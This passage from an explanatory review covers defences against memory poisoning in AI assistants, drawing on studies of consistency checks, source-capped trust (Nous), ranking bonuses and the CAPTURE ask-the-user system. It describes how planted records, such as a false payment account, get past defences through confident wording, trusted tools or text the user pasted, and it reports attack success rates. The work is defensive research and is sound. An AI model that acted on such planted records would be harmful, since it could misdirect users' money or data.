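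The write-time defences that Gao and colleagues tested blocked, on average, 40.2% of the cases of direct overwriting, while in 25.8% the planted record entered memory, came up in retrieval and influenced the answer. The same happened in 47.2% of cases where the record causes harm only in a certain situation. When harm required several records, 38.6% of attacks failed because the records entered memory but did not all come up together in retrieval. When they did, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time.

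The effect on honest updates is less clear. Accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%, but the honest records in that test entered memory without going through the check. For defences with adjustable thresholds, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of clean records in a separate calibration set. If the consistency check kept the same share of honest records in real conversations, it would reject about one in seven.

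They also ran a control that rejects every new record. In a test where the answer depended on a legitimate update, the control's attack success rate was 3.7%, but its accuracy was only 2.2%. Results for the consistency check on the same test would be the most useful evidence of how much it would impair a personal assistant.

### False alarms in ordinary use

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of memory defences when nobody is attacking. It did not test voting, clustering or any other defence that compares records. The nearest defence was a retrieval filter in which a model decides separately whether to trust each record. Another defence screened each turn of conversation before it was stored.

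The tests used five conversations from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues with questions about them. The retrieval filter dropped only 2.2% of the records it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one record. An audit of 50 dropped records found good reason to drop only 2. Another 26 were relevant to the question, although dropping them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases. Overall accuracy changed by +0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8. The filter increased token use by 3.0%.

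Screening before storage blocked 0.4% of turns and added 1.5% to token use. Bhowmik suggests that context explains part of the difference between this screen and the retrieval filter, because the screen receives a whole turn and its speaker, while the filter receives a short extracted fact without its source or the question. The two defences also used different prompts, so the test can't isolate the cause.

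The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about consistency checks because they do the most damage when honest records disagree, and according to the study of belief-based memory described next, LoCoMo seldom contains such conflicts. Bhowmik also tested a provenance check, but it could not block anything because the LoCoMo conversations don't record where each turn came from.

### Limiting trust by source

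*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) proposes Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as each city where the user might live. Each new report shifts these probabilities according to how reliable it seems. One way to estimate reliability is from wording, so that "I think" counts for less than "confirmed". But an attacker can word planted statements confidently, and such statements received a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

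Nous therefore takes the lower of two values:

$$r=\min(\text{source trust},\;\text{content trust})$$

Confident wording can't raise a report's trust above the limit for its source. If a fact has two possible values, the formulas imply that each report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). The factor is 9 at a trust of 0.9, 1 at 0.5, and 0.25 at 0.2, so repeating a claim through a source with a trust of 0.2 makes the claim less likely.

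Singh tested this in a simulation with four trusted reports of the true value and up to 50 planted reports from a source with a trust of 0.2. No attack succeeded in 400 trials per setting. One planted report defeated a memory that keeps the newest value or bases trust on wording, and ten defeated a majority vote.

The protection holds for any number of reports if the source's trust is at most 0.5, but it fails above about 0.55. At 0.55, each report multiplies the odds by 1.22. If a new value starts with odds of 1 to 100, as in one of Singh's examples, about 23 reports would put it ahead. The limit of 0.5 assumes two possible values. By the same formulas, it falls to 0.25 when the memory holds four values, so a fact with a long history would need stricter limits on its sources.

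The formulas handle the designer's move well. If she tells the assistant directly and the source has a trust of 0.9, Bristol starts at odds of 1 to 100 and overtakes Leeds at the third mention, however many older records name Leeds. In Singh's own tests, Nous picked up every recent change, while choosing the most frequent value missed them all.

The payment account is harder to judge because the simulation always began with trusted reports, and the designer's memory contains none. If Nous treats "unknown" as a possible value, as it does in one example, an account named by a distrusted web page stays less likely than "unknown". Without that option, the planted account would be the only candidate.

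### What a limit on trust costs

This rule treats true information from a distrusted source the same way as false information. When Singh sent honest corrections through a source with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If the assistant learned of the designer's move only through forwarded emails with that level of trust, more such emails would lower the probability it assigns to Bristol.

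A trusted source can also carry hostile text. When planted reports passed through a tool that the system trusted, attacks again succeeded 100% of the time. To prevent this, the memory has to track the original source of each text through every tool and summary. Singh showed in a small demonstration that a version with this tracking resisted the attack, but did not build tracking for a full system. The simulation was also given the correct trust level for every source, which a real assistant would have to work out.

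Karunanidhi tested a softer approach that adds a bonus for trusted sources when ranking records. At the original setting, the bonus could overcome a similarity advantage of 0.175, but planted records gained 0.32 by resembling the question, and the defence made no measurable difference. A larger bonus, which could overcome an advantage of about 0.54, raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most of the untrusted records were harmless. But when the answers came from untrusted sources, no record containing them reached the model for any of 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

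An assistant could easily face this situation, since bank statements, bookings and delivery notices often arrive by email. Karunanidhi proposes capping the number of untrusted records among the retrieved results instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested the idea. A cap would keep useful emails available, but it would also let the planted payment account through unless the assistant refused to send money based only on an untrusted record.

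Gao and colleagues had a similar problem when they discounted records by source, multiplying a record's relevance by 0.7 if it came from the user, 0.4 if from a tool and 0.3 if from another agent. This lowered the attack success rate only from 62.6% to 52.4%. A discount changes what the model reads only when other records compete for the same retrieval slots, and a planted record about an unusual subject may have no competitors.

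### Asking the user

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on rules that consider only the source of a new claim and how long ago the user last confirmed the old belief. Let *F* be the share of planted claims that a rule accepts and *R* the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Against the most capable attacker their model allows,

$$F+R\ge 1-\delta$$

where δ measures how different planted claims and genuine changes look to the rule, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts 10% of planted claims must reject at least 60% of genuine changes.

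Asking the user avoids this limit because the reply adds new information. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile when the burden of asking plus the chance of a wrong reply is lower than the error rate of the best rule that doesn't ask. For example, if that rule is wrong 20% of the time, replies are wrong 5% of the time, and the burden of asking is equivalent to a 10% chance of error, the assistant should ask.

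Their system, CAPTURE, has a trained model choose among six actions for each new claim. It can keep the old belief, add a new one, replace the old one, or limit it to a context such as work. It can also ask the user, or hold the claim back until something confirms it. These are results from simulated conversations:

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored as changes |
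|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer recent records | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Judge by source only | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE learned from examples made by the same generator as the test conversations. Another model trained on those examples was only 4.4 points worse at resisting attacks, so about half of CAPTURE's advantage over judging by source came from the training. An attacker who adapted to the trained model with access to it succeeded 24.7% of the time, and a simple provenance filter was slightly more secure against such an attacker. In the ordinary test, about half of the successful attacks involved hostile text that the user had pasted into the conversation, which made it look like the user's own.

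Holding back the claim about the payment account would help, since CAPTURE can't use a held record in an answer and deletes it after about 14 days without confirmation. But it would also delete a true account that the designer mentioned only once. CAPTURE generates a question when the choice of action is uncertain, and a plausible record that contradicts nothing may not trigger one. An assistant could require confirmation for every record that directs money, whether or not it conflicts with anything.

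### Where comparison still helps

Comparison is more useful for facts that come up often. If an attacker plants a false record of a move to Bristol, the assistant can see that it conflicts with five records naming Leeds. A real move would create the same conflict, so the assistant should ask the designer instead of going with the majority. CAPTURE's settings allow at most about one question per twelve interactions, so the assistant has to save its questions for conflicts where a mistake can be expensive, such as a delivery address or bank account, rather than use them on minor ones, such as the name of a dentist.

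Shared knowledge bases offer more to compare, because several people may record the same fact for different reasons. In a company's memory, a supplier's bank account might appear in the contract, in the accounting system and on two years of invoices. A planted record with a new account would contradict all of them. The supplier may have changed banks, but the conflict gives the accounts department a reason to phone before paying.
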